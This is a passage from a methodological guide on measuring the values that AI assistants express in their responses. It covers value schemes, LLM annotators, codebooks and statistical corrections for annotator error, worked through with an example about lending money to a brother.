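The number of clusters should be varied too, but the ARI can mislead here because it falls even when a finer grouping only subdivides a coarser one. For example, if a second run keeps {1, 2, 3} and splits {4, 5, 6} into {4, 5} and {6}, the ARI is 0.71. It is more useful to check whether A still writes more about family than B with 20, 40 and 60 topics. Each of these models also needs to be run with several seeds. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found that the seed mattered most for LDA with five topics and least with 200, among the numbers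 it tried.

Even a very stable result can be wrong. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 artificial corpora from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each 50 times. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. The main exception was a set of topics with no words in common, where LDA recovered the top ten words almost perfectly. NPMI also indicated the correct number of topics, ten, in that case, but it generally indicated fewer when topics overlapped. Similarly, a model could merge "family loyalty" with "family conflict" into a coherent and repeatable topic, which would remove the distinction the researcher cares about. Pan and colleagues' clusters of questions are a real example of a repeatable grouping that does not track values.

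### Separating discovery from testing

Suppose A and B do not differ, and the researcher compares them on all 40 topics at the usual 5% significance level. On average, two topics will show a "significant" difference by chance, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 87%. A researcher who reports only the family topic will be overconfident. Trying several numbers of topics, merging some and rewriting labels adds more chances to find a difference, even if the researcher does not do these things for that purpose.

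*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) adds a subtler problem, which is that random assignment can change what an experiment measures. Ordinary standard errors do not take this into account. In the paper's imaginary experiment on four people, persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals if they receive a certain message and about taxes if they don't. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarisation with the message and immigration without it. If chance assigns the message to persons 1 and 2, the researcher sees only morals and immigration and builds categories for those. If it goes to persons 3 and 4, the categories are taxes and polarisation. Sending every prompt to both A and B largely avoids this problem, since the researcher sees both responses to each one, but it does not prevent overfitting.

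The paper's remedy is to split the texts at random into a training set and a test set, by default in equal halves. The researcher explores the training set freely and settles on the categories, labels and planned comparisons before using the test set, once, to estimate the differences. Preparatory steps such as choosing which words to remove must also use only the training set. Reading test responses afterwards helps to check that the labels still fit, but changing the categories then would undo the benefit of the split.

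To follow this rule, the researchers had to run a survey experiment a second time. People read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally and wrote what the government should do with him. Some also read that he had earlier served time for a violent crime. After fitting topics to half of 1,000 answers and applying them to the other half, the team realised that some labels were inaccurate. Instead of relabelling the topics, they surveyed another 1,000 people, and two team members independently labelled the new topics before applying them to the test set. The main result held: reading about the violent crime led people to write more about maximum punishment and deportation.

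Model responses should be split into training and test sets by prompt. If responses to one prompt fall in both sets, a quirk of that prompt can create a topic in the training set and then reappear in the test set, making the topic look confirmed. Paraphrases of a prompt should stay in the same set for the same reason.

Splitting also reduces precision. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and five responses to each, testing on half the prompts would widen the margin around 31% from ±2.0 to about ±2.8 points. Researchers who study language models can often avoid this loss by using the whole corpus for discovery and then collecting responses to new prompts for the test, which is much easier than recruiting another thousand people.

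## Classifying the values that responses express

A topic about family loyalty can pass all of these checks and still not show how often A and B express family duty as a value. To count a value, the researcher has to label every response using categories fixed in advance. Two reasonable lists of categories can give quite different results for the same 20,000 responses.

### Choosing the categories

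Many researchers start from Schwartz's ten basic values, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint under social norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
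| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, reflect compatible motives, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

Family duty has no category of its own on this list. "He's your brother and he needs help" expresses benevolence, "our family has always looked after its own" expresses tradition, and "your mother would expect it" appeals to conformity. If assistant A switched from one of these phrases to another, its Schwartz profile would change even though it promoted family duty just as much.

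Moral foundations theory has five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A's appeals to family fit loyalty and care. B's reminder that the user is allowed to say no fits none of the five well, so B could appear to express fewer moral values only because the scheme has no category for this one. Some versions add liberty, which would fit better. Another scheme, morality as cooperation, has seven categories, including family.

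A researcher can also classify responses using the principles that a developer has published for its model. These principles are useful for checking whether the model behaves as its developer intended, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because rivals did not train their models to follow them.

The remaining option is to draw the list from the corpus, as Huang and colleagues did with Claude's conversations. This can reveal values that no theory includes, but the labels need cleaning up. In *Poking the LLMs*, Pretnar Žagar tested GPT models on parliamentary speeches. Without a list, the models returned vague labels and some that are not values, such as "technology" and "investment". With a fixed list, their labels matched the human annotations better, partly because the annotators had worked from the same list.

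### Do human schemes suit models?

Using a human value scheme is practical because it allows comparisons between studies and with surveys of people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* chose Schwartz's theory because researchers have tested it across many cultures and because its circular arrangement of values shows which ones should conflict. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) goes further, arguing that models learned the meanings of words from human language, so instruments that measure human psychology through words should work on them too.

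Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare this to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor will display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, using a model such as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$, $\xi$ is the underlying trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Scores from two groups are comparable only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that people or models with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.8 for people and zero for models, the item measures nothing about the trait in models.

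Human-like scores are weak evidence of invariance. Suppose a model ignores the content of a personality test and answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item. If half the items are reverse-scored, so that a 4 counts as a 2, the model's average is 3, which is within the range of human averages that Sühr and colleagues cite (2.89 to 3.66).

This objection is strongest against claims about traits. The label "benevolence" on a piece of advice describes what a reader would find in the text, and it can be accurate whatever produced the text. The label becomes risky when the researcher also relies on the theory's predictions, for example by assuming that an assistant that often expresses conformity will tend to express tradition, which the theory places next to conformity.

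### Word dictionaries

The oldest automatic method counts words from a list. The second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary has separate lists for the virtues and vices of each foundation. For the loyalty foundation, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives "loyalty" and "allegiance" as examples of virtue words, and "disloyal" and "treason" as examples of vice words.

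Suppose B writes, "You can turn him down without being disloyal." The dictionary finds a loyalty word, although B is saying that loyalty does not require the loan. A's "he would do the same for you" contains none of those four words, and a longer list might miss it too. The method takes little computation and anyone can check why a response received its score, but it measures moral vocabulary more than moral positions.

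Explicitly moral words are an unreliable measure even of people's own moral concerns. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes earlier research in which the link between these words and people's concerns varied across moral foundations. Topic models and other methods that used all of a person's words predicted those concerns considerably better.

Newer versions score words instead of matching them against a list. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary gives each of 3,270 words a probability of belonging to each foundation and a sentiment score, both based on crowdworkers' judgements. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) still uses it to study models as recent as GPT-5.4. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead draws a line in an embedding space from vice words to virtue words, then measures how closely the words of a response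 align with it. By this measure, xAI's models used less language of care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This method can count a word that is close to "loyalty" in the embedding space even if it isn't on a list, but it still scores words rather than what the sentence recommends.

### Trained classifiers

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, trained a classifier on 44,758 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Annotators had labelled these sentences with the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory. For each new sentence, the classifier produces a probability for each value, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no for that value.

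For A's sentence "he's your brother, and you should be there for him", such a classifier might return 0.45 for benevolence and 0.20 for tradition. The sentence would get no label at a threshold of 0.5, benevolence at 0.4, and both labels at 0.15. On Yeste and Rosso's test sentences, the classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the annotators at the usual threshold of 0.5, and 28% more at the single threshold that gave the best average F1 score. When Yeste and Rosso gave each value its own threshold, chosen so that the classifier used the label as often as the annotators did, the total came within 1% of the annotators' total. The average F1 score was the same as with the best single threshold, so the classifier was no better at labelling individual sentences, but its false labels and misses cancelled out in the total. They may not cancel out in a comparison between A and B.

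A classifier trained on manifestos may also misread personal advice. The evidence on how well classifiers transfer to new kinds of text is mixed. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a classifier trained on tweets, news and Reddit comments with a language model given a short prompt. The prompted model did better on three of four new kinds of text. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) found that trained classifiers did better than prompted models on tweets and Reddit comments. The prompted models missed 54% to 89% of the Reddit comments that expressed loyalty.

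This may be partly because they counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, so a model that labelled only the clear cases would miss many. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which allowed for disagreement between annotators, found that language models performed about as well as the best human annotators and missed fewer cases.

### Textual entailment

Textual entailment tests whether a text supports a statement. The researcher writes the value as a sentence, such as "adults should help a sibling who is short of money", and a trained model labels each response as resonating with it, contradicting it or neutral. A's reply about helping a sibling through a bad year resonates with it, and B's reply that the brother's debts are his own contradicts it. Unlike a dictionary, the method can distinguish "lend him the money" from "do not lend him the money".

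Friedman and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2024, before researchers routinely used large general-purpose models for the task. They trained a fairly small language model on 19,804 pairs of texts and statements. The model reached an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set of value statements, but only 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets about political topics. Advice about a brother probably resembles the tweets more than the value statements.

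The statement's wording strongly affects the classification. "Family duty matters" is mild enough that B's "of course family matters, but you can't afford this" would match it. A more specific statement, such as "the user owes her brother help because he is family", would separate A from B. Using several statements per value is safer, since each wording leaves something out.

Friedman and colleagues also used the method on values they had not specified in advance. They asked GPT-4 for 50 casual comments on a news story about colleges dropping standardised tests, half in favour of the tests and half against. The prompts specified each side's views on requiring the tests and on their reliability. A second model extracted the themes of the comments, and the entailment system checked every comment against every theme. The two sides disagreed about the tests, as instructed, but both strongly supported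 fair admissions, which the prompts had not mentioned. GPT-4 may have supplied that value itself, although fairness tends to come up in almost any argument about college admissions.

### LLM annotators

Researchers now often use a large language model to label the responses. They typically give it the codebook, the user's message and the response, and ask for labels in a fixed format with a quotation to support each one.

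Asking a model for all the labels together works better than asking for each one separately. When Chen and colleagues did this for moral foundations in Reddit comments, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. They suggest that a model judges one category better when it considers the others too. For moral foundations, adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning brought no significant further gain. For the less familiar scheme of morality as cooperation, the prompt with definitions did best on four of the seven categories.

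Annotators can misunderstand a category when they are given only its name. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 1,000 short Russian texts to 21 models and asked which of Schwartz's ten values each text expressed. The prompt listed the values without defining them. The 20 models that reliably gave usable answers ranked the right value first 68.3% of the time and in the top three 89.2% of the time. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept only texts on which two other models had agreed.

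In about half the errors, the models chose a neighbouring value, and they often confused two values in only one direction. They labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. In the lending corpus, the same error would classify "anyone in trouble deserves help" as concern for a brother. The errors also varied a lot between models, and one model mistook universalism for benevolence 80% of the time. A researcher who changed annotators halfway through a project could therefore mistake the change for a shift in A's values.

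Repeating a request does not reveal errors that a model makes consistently. Pretnar Žagar ran a GPT model ten times on 20 British speeches and got almost identical labels each time, but few matched the human annotator's.

### Writing a codebook entry

A codebook entry tells the annotator, human or model, when a label applies. An entry for family duty might look like this.

| Part | Family duty |
|---|---|
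| Definition | The response treats being related to someone as a source of obligation. |
| Include | "He's your brother, so help him if you can." Advice that puts his need above the user's own plans because he is family. |
| Exclude | Reasons that would apply equally to a friend, such as a sound plan for repayment. The word "family" with no obligation attached. |
| Borderline | "Say no, because you owe it to your family not to let money come between you." Apply the label, since the obligation comes from the family tie, and record the advice against lending separately. |
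| Position | Supports the value, discusses it without taking a side, or rejects it. |
| Source | The assistant raised it, the user raised it, or the user asked the assistant to voice it. |

The exclusions matter most when two categories are easy to confuse. This codebook would probably also have an entry for kindness, and without the rule about friends, annotators could put the same sentence in either category.

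The position line records whether a response approves of a value, separately from whether the value is present. "You can turn him down without being disloyal" mentions an obligation to family and rejects it, which a plain yes or no would not show. A yes-or-no label can also blur permission with support. For example, "It's fine to lend him the money" permits the loan without recommending it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that a two-way label could not distinguish endorsing an action from permitting it, hedging or refusing to answer, so the study relied on human coding for its main claims. The annotators behind Yeste and Rosso's data made a related distinction between values that a text presents as fulfilled and values it presents as held back, although the classifier merged the two.

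The source line separates the values that an assistant brings to a conversation from those that a user asks it to voice. If a user wants a message persuading her sister that they both owe their brother help, the response will appeal to family duty whichever assistant writes it. Friedman and colleagues similarly note whether each theme belongs to the author or to somebody else in the text. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also separates the values that models express on their own from those they express because they were prompted to.

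How often a model expresses a value depends on what the researcher counts as expressing it. Suppose an annotator finds family duty in 400 of 1,000 responses from model A. In 150 of them, the user had asked for a persuasive message, and in another 50 the response mentions family duty only to reject it. The other 200 support family duty in the model's own advice, but in 120 of those the user had raised it first. Model A then expresses family duty in 40% of responses if every mention counts, 20% if only support in its own advice counts, and 8% if the model must also have introduced the value itself.

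Even a good entry leaves some real disagreement. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people to rate the values in 5,211 social media posts. To save time, raters first marked which broad groups of values were present, then considered the specific values only in those groups. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed equality and did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some saw a reminder to be humble about what we assume of others. The researchers regard both readings as valid. In cases like this, keeping each person's label is more informative than reporting only the majority's.

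### Several labels, scales and blinding

A response can express more than one value. "Help him, but get it in writing so you don't lose your savings" expresses both family duty and security, and an annotator who has to choose one will drop the other. Allowing several labels avoids this, though the percentages for the values may then add up to more than 100. Questionnaire items can also fit more than one value. Chen and colleagues' method linked 17 of the 40 items in a standard Schwartz questionnaire to more than one value, including an item about curiosity that fits both self-direction and stimulation.

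A scale can record how strongly a response expresses a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* uses five steps from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". It also uses pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator chooses which of two responses expresses the value more, or marks a tie. Comparing pairs is useful when nearly every response would get the same score, but it doesn't show how strongly either response expresses the value.

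The annotator should not know which assistant wrote a response. An annotator who expects A to be warm may see benevolence in a neutral sentence. The researcher can remove model names, including self-references, and shuffle the responses from A and B together. Friedman and colleagues similarly asked two people to rate themes without saying whether a human or a machine had extracted them, and the raters could not tell. The annotator does need the user's message, because the response alone often does not show who raised a value.

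### When values collide

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, from September 2026, uses an LLM to annotate responses from ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers took 12 pairs of conflicting values from Schwartz's circle and wrote three scenarios for each pair. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, which sets achievement against benevolence. GPT-4o turned each scenario into several detailed versions. The ten models gave 14,800 responses in total, including their answers to a values questionnaire.

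GPT-4o also judged the responses, giving two scores for each value in the conflict. The similarity score, from 1 to 6, measures how much the author resembles a person for whom the value is a guiding principle. The valence score, from −2 to +2, measures whether the text criticises or defends the value. An essay could defend tradition as good for society and score +2 for valence, even if its author did not seem to live by tradition. The judge's prompt contained the response but not the question, which would have shown whether a user had assigned the view. The researchers therefore compared responses with and without an assigned role.

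Self-direction ranked higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for eight of the ten models, and universalism ranked lower for eight. Conformity fell in priority, while tradition rose. This is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's theory, because the two values are neighbours on the circle and the study set both against the same three values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). The particular scenarios may explain the result, but it is a reason not to assume that the circle describes models as it describes people.

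To test the models under pressure, the researchers used a prompt that announced an emergency, banned compromise and demanded an immediate choice. Security rose in priority in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points, and hedonism fell in all ten, by an average of 0.47. Tradition also fell in nine models, while achievement rose in nine. The prompt's warning of "total systemic failure" makes safety relevant to almost any dilemma, but it probably doesn't fully explain these changes. A milder version without the catastrophe, tested only on Qwen3-Max, produced a similar pattern of changes (a correlation of 0.74 with the standard version).

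The effect of pressure also seems to depend on training. In a side experiment with one older model, Qwen2.5-32B, hedonism rose under pressure before the model was trained to follow instructions and fell under pressure afterwards. Power rose under pressure in both cases, by 2.97 points before that training and 0.77 points after it.

The researchers also asked for essays on the benefits or the drawbacks of each value. When they asked for drawbacks, six values, including achievement and tradition, received negative valence scores in all ten models. Self-direction and universalism did not score negatively in any model, and averaged +0.57 and +0.79. A response that lists drawbacks on request may show only that the model followed the instruction. The difference between values is more informative, because the request was the same for every value.

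When the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat power as their supreme principle, power rose from ninth and tenth place to first by similarity. But when they asked all ten models about the benefits of power, its average valence was still slightly negative, at −0.06. They conclude that a model can act on a value it does not endorse. However, the first prompt assigned a worldview and the second requested an analysis, so comparing both scores on the same responses would be a fairer test.

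### What the judge's correlations validate

All of these results depend on GPT-4o's scores, so the researchers first used the questionnaire to check them. Each model rated from 1 to 6 how well 40 short portraits, such as one of a person who thinks it important to be rich, matched its own operating principles, and gave a sentence or two of reasoning for each. GPT-4o then scored the answers for similarity. The correlation between the models' ratings and GPT-4o's scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across the ten models and averaged 0.874.

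This shows that GPT-4o can recover a rating from an answer written to explain that rating, which is an easy task. It may have been even easier because the answer had to begin with the model's own score, and the paper does not mention removing that score before GPT-4o read the answer. The conflict responses contain no rating and discuss two values at once, so a judge could do well on the questionnaire and still misread them.

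The correlation also doesn't cover valence, since the models did not rate themselves on it. It doesn't show that the scores are at the right level either. If GPT-4o had scored every answer exactly one point above the model's own rating, the correlation would have been 1. A model's self-rating is also not an independent record of its values. A model trained to describe itself as caring could rate itself highly on benevolence, and the judge's score could match that rating, without either score predicting what the model would advise.

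In a second, more relevant check, three data science students scored 150 responses from six of the models. GPT-4o's correlation with them was 0.748 for similarity and 0.735 for valence, close to the students' correlations with one another (0.760 and 0.763). This is decent evidence that GPT-4o scores responses much as these students do. The researchers calculated the correlations separately for each value, and if the students scored only the two values in each conflict, as GPT-4o did, each correlation rests on about 30 responses. If the sample was random, it also included responses written in assigned roles. Arguing for a value rather than against it changed similarity by an average of 2.46 points, a contrast large enough for any rater to see easily. Agreement could be lower on the subtler differences between models' default responses.

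Two raters can also give the same score for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and rationales from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority verdict but weighed considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises differently from people. Similarly, a student and GPT-4o might both give A's reply a 5 for benevolence, the student because the reply recommends the loan and GPT-4o because the tone is warm. A researcher could check for this by asking both to mark the sentence that decided the score.

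## Checking classifiers and correcting their errors

To find out how many of an annotator's labels are wrong, and whether the errors raise one model's rate more than another's, a researcher needs people to label a random sample of responses without seeing the annotator's labels. A high correlation with human scores does not show either of these things.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Suppose an LLM annotator and a person each label the same 400 responses from A for family duty.

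| | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: yes | 80 | 44 | 124 |
| Annotator: no | 16 | 260 | 276 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

If the person's labels count as correct, the table gives three basic measures.

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the annotator finds: 80/96, or 0.83.
- Specificity is the share of the other responses that it correctly leaves unlabelled: 260/304, or 0.86.
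- Precision is the share of its labels that are right: 80/124, or 0.65.

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here it is 0.73.

The annotator and the person agree on 340 of the 400 responses, or 85%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If they had handed out labels at random, with the annotator saying yes 31% of the time and the person 24%, they would still have agreed on $0.31 \times 0.24 + 0.69 \times 0.76$, or 60%, of responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

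$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.63$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters most for rare values. If people see a value in only 2% of responses, an annotator that never uses the label agrees with them 98% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

People often disagree with one another too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers compared 400 pairs of responses and, for each pair, either chose the better response or called it a tie. They agreed on 66.5% of the pairs (kappa = 0.48). It would be unreasonable to expect an LLM annotator to agree with either of them much more often than that.

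Neither agreement nor kappa shows the direction of the errors. In the table, the annotator makes 44 false labels and 16 misses, so it overstates A's rate by seven points (31% instead of 24%). With 30 of each, it would agree with the person just as often but report the correct rate.

### How errors distort comparisons

Suppose another annotator looks for advice to be open with the user's husband about the loan. It finds this advice in 12% of A's responses and 8% of B's, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The observed rate $p$ includes correct labels and false ones:

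$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ is recall and $q_0$ is specificity. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have long used to correct the results of screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For A, this is $(0.12 - 0.05)/0.85$, or 8.2%, and for B, $(0.08 - 0.05)/0.85$, or 3.5%. A therefore gives this advice more than twice as often as B, though its raw rate is only one and a half times B's. About 38% of the labels on A's responses are false, compared with 60% of those on B's, because false labels make up a larger share when true cases are rarer. Precision measured on one model's responses therefore does not apply to another's.

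The calculation assumes that the annotator is equally accurate on both assistants. If A often mentions the husband in passing and the annotator mistakes this for advice, the annotator's specificity will be lower for A than for B. The next table varies the specificity for B and keeps it at 0.95 for A, so A's corrected rate stays at 8.2%.

| Specificity on B's responses | B's corrected rate | A's lead |
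|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.7 points |
| 0.97 | 5.7% | 2.5 points |
| 0.99 | 7.9% | 0.4 points |

A small human check is too imprecise to show which row is right. With 200 responses that lack the advice, an estimated specificity of 0.95 has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison between models much worse. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with one set of error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

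The correction magnified the error because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

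Error rates may also change with the kind of text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model had a recall of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, but the sample used to measure them had no pairs in which people wrote both comments. The paper applied the same correction to those pairs, assuming that the error rates still held, and calls this assumption plausible but untested.

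The formula can return an impossible rate. If the annotator had found advice about the husband in 4% of responses, with the same recall and specificity, the corrected rate would be −1.2%. A negative rate means either that chance lowered the observed rate or that the estimated specificity is wrong.

An annotator with low recall may report almost nothing even when the behaviour is common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI agent's conversations and, in one test, reported no defects at all. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

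### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often annotation errors change a study's conclusion. It uses "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result, intentionally or not, from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. The term comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

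The team collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, including stance, humour and hate speech. They gave the tasks to 18 models, ranging from a billion parameters to GPT-4o, with five to seven prompts per task, and got 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

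For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one regression with the human labels and another with each set of model labels, about 1.4 million regressions in total. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one in statistical significance or direction. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and labels from the smallest models about 50%, compared with about 53% for random labels. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in 4%.

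Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it. The models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but increasing size alone brought diminishing returns. Moving from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model to its 70-billion-parameter model cut the error rate only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

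On one task, even a model with an F1 score of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when the few errors fall mainly in one of the two groups, as with the mentions of the husband in A's responses. The error rate was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed on a task.

The study is only weak evidence that prompt wording matters little. Whether a prompt included examples, and how detailed it was, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain, but they could explain only 15% of the total. Their analysis also held the F1 score constant, so it would miss most of the benefit of a better prompt, which would come from raising that score.

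Choosing among prompts and models after seeing the results could change a study's conclusions. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could have produced a false difference in 70% of cases.

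For the lending corpus, the researcher should therefore choose the annotator and its prompt before comparing A with B, and report every combination tried. If the difference between A and B disappears under an equally reasonable prompt, it depends too much on the prompt to support a claim about either assistant.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate directly, without calculating recall or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the annotator's average error on a human-checked sample and subtract it from the annotator's estimate for the whole corpus:

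$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the annotator's label (1 for yes, 0 for no), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of unchecked responses and $n$ is the number of checked ones.

Suppose the annotator finds family duty in 30% of 10,000 responses from A. The 400 responses in the first table are a separate random sample, collected in the same way. The annotator found family duty in 31% of them and the person found it in 24%, so the annotator overstates the rate by seven points. The corrected estimate is $30 - 7 = 23\%$.

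The 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the annotator's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. The annotator's label was too high by one on 44 responses, too low by one on 16 and right on the rest. The variance of its errors is therefore $60/400 - 0.07^2$, or 0.145. The variance of its labels is $0.3 \times 0.7$, or 0.21. This gives a margin of ±3.8 points, only slightly narrower than the ±4.2 points from the 400 human labels alone. In effect, the 10,000 automatic labels are worth about 75 more human ones.

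A less accurate annotator would make matters worse. If it had agreed with the person on only 80% of responses while overstating the rate by the same seven points, the margin would be ±4.4 points, wider than with no annotator at all. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much the annotator counts:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda(\bar{f}_{\text{unchecked}} - \bar{f}_{\text{checked}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the annotator. The software chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the narrowest interval. For the responses in the table, this $\lambda$ is about 0.56. The next table compares the results, assuming one response per prompt.

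| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 24% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 22.5% | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23% | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | 23.4% | ±3.3 points |

Using the annotator alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes-or-no labels.

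Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the older formula still has an advantage when the value is more common in the checked sample than in the corpus. The formula remains valid as long as recall and specificity are the same in the sample and the corpus. Prediction-powered inference is generally not valid in this case, because the annotator's average error changes with the true rate.

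Lee and colleagues also worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone for the same effort. By their formula, with recall and specificity both at 0.90, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. For rarer values, such as openness with the husband, human labels alone would be more precise. None of the seven language models they tested as judges was accurate enough to beat human labels on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

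### Correcting a regression

A researcher may also want to know how the difference between A and B changes when the prompt mentions the user's mother. Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, extends the correction to regressions like this one. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) start by predicting each response's human label from the annotator's label and other known facts. They then replace the label with

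$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

where $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction, $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the response and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher selected it for checking.

Suppose $\pi_i$ is 0.04, the prediction is 0.8 and the person decides that the response does not express family duty. The new label is $0.8 + 25 \times (0 - 0.8)$, or −19.2. This makes no sense as a label for one response, but the checked response also represents 24 similar ones that nobody checked. On average, these corrections cancel the errors in the predictions. The researcher only needs to know the selection probabilities, and none of them can be zero.

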